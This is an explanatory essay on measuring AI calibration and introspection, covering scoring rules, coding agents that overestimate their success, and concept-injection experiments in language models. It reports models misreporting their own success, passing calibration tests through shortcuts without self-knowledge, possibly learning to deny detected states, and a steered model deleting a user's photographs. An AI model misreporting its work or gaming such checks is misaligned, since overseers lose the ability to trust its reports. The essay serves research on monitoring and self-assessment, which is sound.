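Three hypothetical agents each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The steady agent always states a confidence of 0.7. The discerning agent states 0.9 on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right. It states 0.5 on the other 50 and gets 25 right. The overconfident agent always states 0.99.

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and an agent that always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The steady agent scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Allan Murphy, who later wrote about Finley's tornado forecasts, showed in 1973 that the score has three parts:

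Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate in each group. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, so it rises when an agent's confidence sorts its answers into more and less accurate groups. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall success rate, and it equals 0.21 for all three agents.

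AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The discerning agent's 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and 850 are ties, so the agent's AUROC is (1,125 + 425) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.74.

| Agent | Calibration error | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
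|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (always 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Discerning (0.9 or 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Overconfident (always 0.99) | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.5 |

The steady agent and the discerning agent have the same calibration error, but only the discerning agent's confidence helps identify its errors. AUROC ignores the level of confidence, so it would still be 0.74 if the discerning agent said 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. The Brier score reflects both poor calibration and a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, but it also depends on how easy the questions are. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always says 0.95 scores about 0.05, far better than the discerning agent, even though its confidence doesn't help identify any of its errors.

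### Separating self-monitoring from skill

Some agents only say whether they think they are right. For these, researchers often use d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes. Here a hit is a right answer that the agent claims is right, and a false alarm is a wrong answer that it claims is right. Then

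d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the discerning agent's 0.9 counts as "yes" and its 0.5 as "no", its hit rate is 45 ÷ 70 and its false-alarm rate 5 ÷ 30, which gives a d′ of about 1.33. An agent that says yes equally often to its right and wrong answers has a d′ of zero.

Psychologists also use d′ for the task itself, for example to measure how well someone can tell two similar patterns apart. A person who sees the patterns clearly has better evidence for both her answers and her confidence. Maniscalco and Lau therefore introduced meta-d′, the task d′ that would best account for a person's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives the M-Ratio. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has an M-Ratio of 0.5, while someone with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.8 has an M-Ratio of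 0.8. The second person's confidence separates her right and wrong answers less well, but she makes better use of what she perceives.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of metacognition on existing data from tasks with two possible answers. He first corrupted a few per cent of the confidence ratings, lowering them for right answers and raising them for wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should. But meta-d′ and AUROC rose by more than two standard deviations when the task became easier, so a higher AUROC may mean only that an agent had easier questions. The M-Ratio removed most of this effect, although it overcorrected slightly.

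The M-Ratio has a different weakness, in that people's scores on different days agree poorly. Even with 400 answers from each day, the reliability was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The number of answers matters for every measure. Rahnev found that scores from two halves of the same data had an average correlation of 0.42 with 50 answers and 0.86 with 100. A self-monitoring score from a few dozen questions is therefore weak evidence about an agent.

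### How well people judge their abilities

People usually rate an ability as a whole instead of giving a probability for each answer. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared such ratings with test scores, grades or the judgements of supervisors and teachers. The average correlation was 0.29. If ratings and abilities both follow normal curves, the person with the higher self-rating in a pair is the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a similar correlation of 0.32.

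The averages for the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling whether someone is lying, to 0.63 for competence in a language. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains much of this difference. Language learners constantly find out whether others understand them, but people seldom learn whether someone they suspected of lying had lied. This fits Spener's argument that people can trust their judgements about themselves where everyday life corrects those judgements.

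Specific ratings were also more accurate than general ones, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.18. "I can make this free throw" is a better guide to performance than "I am athletic", partly because people can define "athletic" by the sports they are good at. A percentage for "all of myself" is about as general as a self-rating can be. Ratings made after doing the task were barely more accurate than those made beforehand, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.27.

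These correlations probably understate how well people know themselves, because supervisors misjudge people too. Correcting for measurement error in ten meta-analyses raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35. Correlations also don't measure bias, so the correlation could be perfect even if everyone overrated themselves by 20 points.

Questionnaires about people's skills or thinking habits raise a further problem, because the questions may not match the test. Kramer and Tree (2023), in *Investigating people's metacognitive insight into their own face abilities*, note that several studies found only a moderate link between how good people say they are with faces and how well they do in the laboratory. But the questionnaires and the tests tend to concern different situations, so a moderate link need not mean poor self-knowledge. *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving*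 raises a similar concern about research on learning, where few studies have compared questionnaires with recordings of students thinking aloud or with students' judgements of their own answers.

People who are good at a task may also know better when they are right. In *Face matching and metacognition*, participants decided whether photographs showed the same person, and confidence separated right from wrong answers better among those who were good at it. Some of that advantage may come from skill at the task instead of self-monitoring, since Rahnev found that most simple measures of this separation rise when a task is easier.

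### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks. The researchers drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions are checked by automated tests. Solutions to these tasks change 107 lines in about four files on average. Three models attempted them: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

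For each task, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. After the work, it also saw the finished solution. In a variant of this review, Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for bugs before estimating.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
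| **Tasks solved** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Predicted before the work** | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| **Predicted after the work** | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| **Predicted after looking for bugs** | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC before the work** | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| **AUROC after the work** | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| **AUROC after looking for bugs** | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Before the work, and in the ordinary review after it, all three models expected to succeed at least twice as often as they did. Their confidence was also a weak predictor of which tasks they would fail, and Gemini's confidence after the work barely predicted this at all. Across all models and methods, the agents gave at least a 70% chance of success to 62% of the failed tasks, but less than a 30% chance to only 11% of the successful ones.

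All three models had a slightly lower AUROC after seeing the finished solution than before the work began. The differences are small enough to be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution may reassure an agent that would otherwise think about how hard the task is. In one case, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, that it might not find the name of a particular browser setting. After seeing a solution that looked sound, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

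The agents lost confidence as they worked. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. For all three models, average confidence fell by almost the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so a user who stopped a run when the agent's confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

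Asking agents to look for bugs lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. In one task, an ordinary reviewer approved a one-line change with 85% confidence, while the agent looking for bugs correctly noticed that later code would drop the new information, and gave 25%. But lower estimates don't necessarily distinguish successes from failures any better. GPT's fell by about the same amount on successful tasks (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). Claude's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these two models found some real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. The search for bugs also more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

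Agreement among the models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before starting work, all three agreed on whether they would succeed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. After looking for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks and were right 38% of the time when they agreed. Monitors with a shared blind spot would also often agree and be wrong.

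Gemini solved only 22 of the study's 100 tasks, so the AUROC figures are imprecise. The agent that gave the estimate was not the one that did the work, so it could judge a solution but not remember writing it. All three models have since been replaced by newer ones, which may be overconfident to a different degree. But Kaddour and colleagues report that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found overconfidence in every model it tested, using predictions made before and during coding tasks.

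Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple rule that used only the number of the current step. Combining all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks. The paper adds that calibration on single steps does not carry over to a whole task. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in each of ten steps and gets each one right 90% of the time. It is well calibrated on every step, but its chance of getting all ten right is about 35% if the errors are independent and 90% if they always occur together.

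A model's confidence can also be informative on one set of questions and useless on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, a small exploratory study, Oliveira (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash twelve factual questions. The model gave eleven answers a confidence of 100 and the twelfth 95, but the scoring program marked only eight as right, rejecting one of the others only for an extra middle initial. This is close to the overconfident agent in the example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied its confidence much more on the same questions. Yet when Gemini rated its confidence from 1 to 10 on 24 other questions, its ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with whether it was right.

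### Passing the test without self-knowledge

The steady agent gets a perfect calibration score by quoting its average success rate, which somebody else could have told it. A similar shortcut works when models only say whether they know an answer. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. A model that always says yes is right about itself exactly as often as it gets the trivia right. All three commercial models did worse than they would have by always saying yes, just as Finley did worse than a constant forecast of no tornado.

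| | GPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivia answers that were right** | 85.2% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| **Correct statements about knowing the answer** | 84.7% | 90.7% | 81.9% |
| **d′** | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The percentage of correct statements is also a misleading way to rank the models. Gemini had the highest percentage but the lowest d′, because it said yes to almost everything. Going by the published rates, it claimed to know about 88% of the answers it got wrong, compared with about 53% for Claude.

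Someone can also correct an agent's confidence afterwards. If an agent is right 70% of the time when it says 0.99, a user can read 0.99 as 0.7. The overconfident agent then matches the steady one without gaining any self-knowledge. Kaddour and colleagues applied a more flexible correction, Platt scaling, to the estimates GPT gave after doing the work. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that GPT achieved by looking for bugs. An error of 0.01 is smaller than chance would usually produce on 100 new tasks, so the correction was probably fitted to the same tasks it was tested on. Either way, a correction that keeps the estimates in the same order doesn't change AUROC.

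An agent can be calibrated even without a stable success rate. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses his forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, while knowing nothing about what causes them. This holds even if the weather depends on his past forecasts and his method. He must make the random choice after the opponent has settled the day's weather, because an opponent who knew each forecast in advance could defeat him with the same snow trick that works against Dawid's forecaster.

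To see why this can work, suppose it has rained on 50% of the days when the forecaster said 40%, and on 40% of the days when he said 50%. He tosses a coin to choose between the two forecasts. Rain worsens his record for 40% if he chose 40%, but improves his record for 50% if he chose 50%. Dry weather has the opposite effects, so no pattern of weather can keep worsening both records.

Dawid's coherent forecaster had to believe that he would be well calibrated, whether or not he was. Foster and Vohra's forecaster will actually be well calibrated, although he understands nothing about the weather. An agent that learned the result of every task could use the same method to forecast its own successes and failures. In the long run it would pass a calibration test, even if it had no idea which task it would fail next.

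### Scoring against a baseline

These shortcuts are easier to spot if the tester compares the agent with a simple rule that needs no self-monitoring. A common choice is a rule that always states the overall success rate:

skill = 1 − (agent's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means the agent did as well as the rule, and a negative number means it did worse. The steady agent has a skill of 0, the discerning agent about 0.19 and the overconfident agent −0.40.

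The coding agents did badly on this measure. Their Brier scores after the work were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. Always stating each model's actual success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, so the skill scores are about −0.8, −2.8 and −0.8. That comparison is unfair to the agents because nobody knew those rates beforehand. But even always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and none of the models beat that before the work, after it or after looking for bugs.

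Positive skill does not show that an agent monitors itself. Half of the discerning agent's questions might be about geography, which it gets right 90% of the time, and half about law, which it gets right 50% of the time. It could earn its whole score by recognising the subject and quoting its success rate for that subject. If so, its skill would fall to zero when the tester used those two rates as the baseline. The rule Lin and colleagues used, based only on the step number, is a baseline of this stricter kind. An agent can beat it only if its confidence reflects something about the particular run.

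### What training in self-assessment teaches

Park and colleagues trained a model to assess itself better by making many slightly altered copies of it and moving it towards the copies that scored highest. A copy scored two points for a right answer it labelled as known, none for a wrong answer it labelled as known, and one for any answer it labelled as unknown, whether right or wrong. If they had rewarded only accurate self-assessment, a model could have earned full marks by answering every question wrongly and labelling every answer as unknown.

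The training raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the commercial models. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions, to other languages and to invented facts that the model had learned beforehand. The trained model was still far from perfect, since the published rates imply that it claimed to know the answers to roughly 71% of the questions it got right and 31% of those it got wrong.

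In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to choose the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. After training, their predictions correlated with their accuracy at 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because Yax and colleagues read the later predictions from the network's internal numbers instead of asking the models.

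They then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of a model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over them. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if the most likely option is correct and 1% otherwise.

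On questions similar to those in the training data, the predictions matched accuracy more closely than consistency. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic questions and tested on similar ones, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On less familiar questions, the predictions matched consistency more closely. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on a different medical topic, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

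Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, which an observer could also learn. They suggest the models also learned how settled they are on an answer, which comes from their own state and is useful on any subject. Park and colleagues' model may also have relied on how settled it was when it faced new questions, although they did not test this. A model can use its own consistency to detect that it is guessing, but not to detect a falsehood it has learned as firmly as a truth.

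## How much of what happens in itself does an agent notice?

A calibration test needs only answers that someone can score. Coverage is harder to measure, because an auditor has to find the events that the agent missed and may overlook some too. An experimenter can avoid this problem by causing the events herself, so that she knows how many there were.

She also needs sham trials, in which she follows the same procedure but changes nothing. An agent that reports a change on a sham trial has raised a false alarm. Without sham trials, an agent that always claimed to notice something would appear to have full coverage. With them, she can use the measure that Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts:

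score = share of changes reported − share of sham trials with a false alarm

An agent that reports a change on every trial scores 1 − 1, or 0, and so does one that never reports any.

Some events, such as lapses of attention, are hard to produce on purpose. For these, experimenters check on the agent at random moments, as Hurlburt did with his beeper, and estimate the number of events from the sample.

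### Swapped choices and wandering minds

Choice blindness experiments secretly change the result of a person's decision and test whether she notices. A participant looks at photographs of two faces and points to the one she prefers. On some trials, the experimenter uses sleight of hand to give her the other photograph, then asks why she chose it. He knows when he swapped the photographs, so he can count the swaps she missed. People often fail to notice, and some give reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

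The result depends on what the experimenter counts as noticing. Some participants may object at once, while others mention a suspicion only when asked afterwards. Counting only immediate objections gives the lowest coverage. Asking questions at the end may raise it, particularly if an interviewer first helps participants go back over how they chose. But the questions may also suggest to participants that something was wrong, so the experimenter should ask the same questions of people whose photographs were not swapped.

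A swap tests self-knowledge only indirectly, because it changes the photograph the participant is holding and not what went on in her mind when she chose. She may have known exactly why she preferred the first face and then failed to compare the new photograph with her memory of it. Still, if she explains a choice she never made, her explanation can't be a memory of making it.

Studies of mind-wandering examine lapses of attention that occur without the experimenter causing them. Participants read a long text and press a key whenever they notice that their attention has drifted. The experimenter also interrupts them at random moments to ask whether they were attending to the text. The key presses record the lapses that readers notice themselves, and the answers to the interruptions show how much of the time their attention is elsewhere, whether or not they had noticed.

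An invented example shows why experimenters need both counts. Two people each read for an hour with 40 interruptions, and their lapses last 30 seconds on average.

| | Rested reader | Tired reader |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses | 6 | 6 |
| Interruptions that found a lapse | 4 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Estimated time off the text | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Estimated number of lapses | 12 | 36 |
| Estimated coverage | 50% | 17% |

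The tired reader's mind wanders three times as much as the rested reader's, but she presses the key no more often because she notices a smaller share of her lapses. The estimated share each reader notices depends on the assumed length of a lapse, and both estimates would double if lapses lasted a minute.

The reader's answers when interrupted are still self-reports, but she only has to say what she was thinking a moment ago, the kind of report Ericsson and Simon consider most reliable.

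### Planting a concept in a language model

With a language model, an experimenter can plant an event inside the agent itself. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models. His method, concept injection, works as follows for the concept "bread":

1. He records the model's activations when it is about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtracts its average activations for other words. This leaves a list of numbers v that represents bread.
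2. He tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On injection trials, he changes the activations h at one layer to h + αv while the model reads the question and answers it. The number α sets the strength. On sham trials, he leaves the activations alone.
5. Another model judges the reply. To succeed, the model has to claim that it detects a thought and name the right concept.

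The model also has to make the claim before it mentions the concept. Otherwise it could start writing about bread and then infer from its own text that someone had injected the idea.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of injection trials, and none of the standard models raised a false alarm in 100 sham trials. The 20% rate applies to the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It also depends on telling the model about injection in advance. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injection.

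By the rule of three, no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A 3% rate would matter little if half of all conversations contained an injection. But if only one in 1,000 did, even a model with a 1% false-alarm rate that detected 20% of injections would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct report.

Injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. A model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept. So in another version, Lindsey told the model it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

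One of Lindsey's other experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The models evidently consult their earlier activations to judge what they intended, so an experimenter can mislead them by changing those activations.

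### What are the models detecting?

A model may notice that something has changed without noticing what. To separate the two, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, and leaving out incoherent replies, the results were:

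| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect a thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms on sham trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. If it had dimly sensed the concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald think that a model detects an anomaly and then guesses its content, and that it guesses correctly because the injection also pushes it to talk about that concept. Consistent with this, the model named the concept correctly much less often when they stopped injecting before it began to reply. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has happened to them and then make up what it was.

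Their controls also show that sham trials can understate false alarms. At one setting where the effect seemed genuine, they injected a concept into Qwen and asked it unrelated questions. It said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a tendency to say yes doesn't account for the whole effect at that setting. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

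*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) objects that Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model that detects only that its state is unusual gives the same answers as one that detects interference with its activations. The paper adds a third condition, "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it, but nobody interferes with its activations.

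Singh and colleagues first offered the models two answers, an injected thought or no disturbance. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B rarely raised false alarms on ordinary trials without an injection and detected a fair share of the injections, as the Claude models had. But they also frequently reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose the injected thought too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers and failed with three.

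How much this matters depends on which event the model is supposed to detect. Suppose a model reports an injection on 40 of 100 injected trials, none of 100 sham trials and 40 of 100 gaslight trials. It has made no false alarms if it is supposed to detect unusual states, but if it is supposed to detect altered activations, its 40 reports on gaslight trials are false alarms and its report accuracy is 50%. A user who wants to know whether someone has tampered with a model needs it to detect altered activations.

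Singh and colleagues also want evidence that a model represents its own state before they would say it introspects in a strong sense. They note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large. Such a rule could have excellent coverage without representing anything about the state. They also re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers given only the input predicted the labels equally well.

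### From a change to a report

Mechanistic work can rule out some of these explanations by tracing how a change in the activations leads to a report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, did this with Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They found two groups of features, or patterns within the activations. Shortly after the injection, "evidence carrier" features respond to the change and suppress "gate" features late in the network, which normally push the model to answer no. The model can then answer yes. Naming the concept depends largely on other, later parts of the network.

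They also tested whether some injections merely push the model towards saying yes. If a single direction made the model say yes, a change along it would produce detections, but the opposite change would not. For 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, both a change and its opposite produced detections. This is good evidence against a simple bias towards yes, but it doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' objection, because a circuit that responds to many kinds of change might also respond to a strange prompt.

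A model's training strongly affects how much it reports. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported detecting a thought on about 40% of injected trials but also on 42.3% of sham trials. OLMo, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, first showed a real difference between injected and sham trials after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Some training seems to hide the ability again. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts. A low detection rate may therefore arise partly because a model doesn't report everything it detects.

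Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid yes-or-no questions in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt, or at none, without changing the text. The model had to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first word of its answer, so it could not learn anything from its own reply.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
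|---|---|---|---|
| Right position named (10% by guessing) | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| "None" when nothing had changed | 89% | 63% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and the results depended heavily on the labels. With digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of the unchanged trials. Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the figures would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

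Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce the answer. A group of "gate heads" influences whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position. When they redirected the router heads towards another position, the models most often named that position instead, so the answers depend on specific parts of the network that carry information about the change. They consider detecting an anomaly this way a form of introspective access.

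Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, doubt that success at such a task shows much. They altered one of nine sentences inside a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to identify which one. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of basic training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even in an untrained network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The change leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can learn to locate it without being able to inspect the rest of its computation.

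The model's accuracy also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues made the change at a slightly later layer. We can therefore infer little about coverage at one layer from a figure measured at another.

### Eight models that noticed almost nothing

Another large study found almost no ability to report changes. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, took over 78,000 measurements on eight open models from seven families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. Each trial began with a question from an ordinary benchmark, such as an arithmetic problem. He altered part of the computation, usually the activations at layer 16, and asked the model whether its computation had changed and how sure it was. He repeated the question under three other conditions:

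- on sham trials, he changed nothing;
- on other trials, he made a random change, which for one model he matched closely to the main change in how much it disturbed the output;
- he also asked a separate, unaltered copy of the model, which saw only the visible text.

The most precise result comes from two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which Ferrara tested with changes of various strengths. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, the models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often on altered trials than on sham ones. Their reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5. Ferrara calculates that the data rule out an AUROC advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points.

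Even the tiny advantage may not be real, because he had left out every pair that contained an unusable reply. When he counted unusable replies as reports of no change, the advantage became a disadvantage.

The comparison of all eight models is much less precise, with 508 pairs in total. It gave a pooled d′ of 0.0000, but two models contributed only 10 and 12 pairs because most of their replies were unusable. Ferrara also tried other layers and other parts of the network on three models and again found reports close to chance.

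Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B both did poorly at telling altered trials from sham ones, but in different ways. Qwen2.5 7B reported no change on every usable trial, altered or sham. Mistral 7B reported a change on 94.9% of altered trials, but it also did so on 89.5% of sham trials, so the high rate is not evidence of good coverage.

The activations nevertheless contained information about whether a trial had been altered. At the layer where Ferrara made the change, a probe distinguished altered trials from sham trials with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. At the later layers he checked, it made no errors on the 48 test cases for each model.

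Ferrara then trained a copy of Qwen on 400 altered and 400 sham examples. When tested on changes that were not in its training data, it answered correctly on all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials, an AUROC of about 1.0. His questions could therefore detect the ability in a model that had it.

The untrained Qwen was less confident that nothing had happened when something had. Its average confidence was 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on altered ones, and it separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. Its yes-or-no answers did not show this difference.

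The next table applies Peirce's measure to several of these tests. It can't be used to rank the models, because the tests differ in the changes made and in what counts as a success. For Lindsey's 20%, for example, the model had to identify the right concept, while in the other rows it only had to claim that it detected a change.

| Model | Study | Changes reported | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
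| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | Lindsey | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 0% | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 27B without refusal | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | Ferrara | 94.9% | 89.5% | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ferrara | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | Ferrara | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

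Ferrara's untrained models may have done so badly for several reasons. They are smaller than most of the others, and he scaled or replaced their activations, which does not add a recognisable concept. He also required answers in a fixed format. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. Ferrara's result is strong evidence about the models he tested under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about large commercial models.

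The results for the trained Qwen come close to verifying a claim of near-perfect self-monitoring, but only for one kind of event, in which someone replaces the activations at layer 16 for the first three tokens (roughly, words) of a prompt. Even for this event, 100 successes out of 100 show only that the model notices at least 97% of cases, with 95% confidence. Ferrara would have needed 299 successes out of 299 to support a claim of 99%. The test did not measure whether the model notices its errors in arithmetic.

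### How far do planted events resemble natural ones?

A planted event can be easier or harder to notice than a natural one. It can be easier because it is larger: in the main comparison by Rubin and colleagues, the added vector was four times as large as the typical activation, and an ordinary slip in reasoning need not cause any such disturbance. It can be harder because, as Lindsey points out, models never encounter concept injection in training, so whatever allows them to detect it must have developed for another purpose. He thinks the most mundane explanation is that models have several separate circuits, each supporting one narrow ability. A model might then notice most natural events of a kind for which it has a circuit but few injections, or the reverse.

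Experiments can get closer to natural events by planting a state that the model already uses. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) did this with a "pain direction", a pattern in the activations that other researchers had found to distinguish descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara added it while three models worked on neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed and let them choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. To check whether the models were only reading their own altered answers, Ferrara also asked them about the same text without the added direction.

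The largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, named pain on none of 2,880 trials. The smaller models almost never did. Pain came up in only one condition, where Llama 3.1 8B named it on 4 of 120 trials with the direction and on 3 of 120 from the text alone. Keeping the direction switched on during the question hardly helped. At about the strength the earlier researchers used, the models named pain on at most 1.9% of trials.

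The state was strong enough to affect behavior. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5 32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under a sadness direction. A probe could also tell the two directions apart almost perfectly, and after training, the smaller models reported the state on every test task.

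The label "pain" may explain some of the failures. When Ferrara asked a model to complete "I feel" with the pain direction applied, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" and never mentioned physical pain. A model that described its state accurately might not have called it pain. But this can't explain most of the failures, because the models usually reported that nothing had changed.

Another approach is to ask the model about something that happens in it without intervention. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models that contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. A typical question asks which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Researchers can check the answer against a log of the computation. Some of these models have 256 experts in each layer,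 so a guess is rarely correct.

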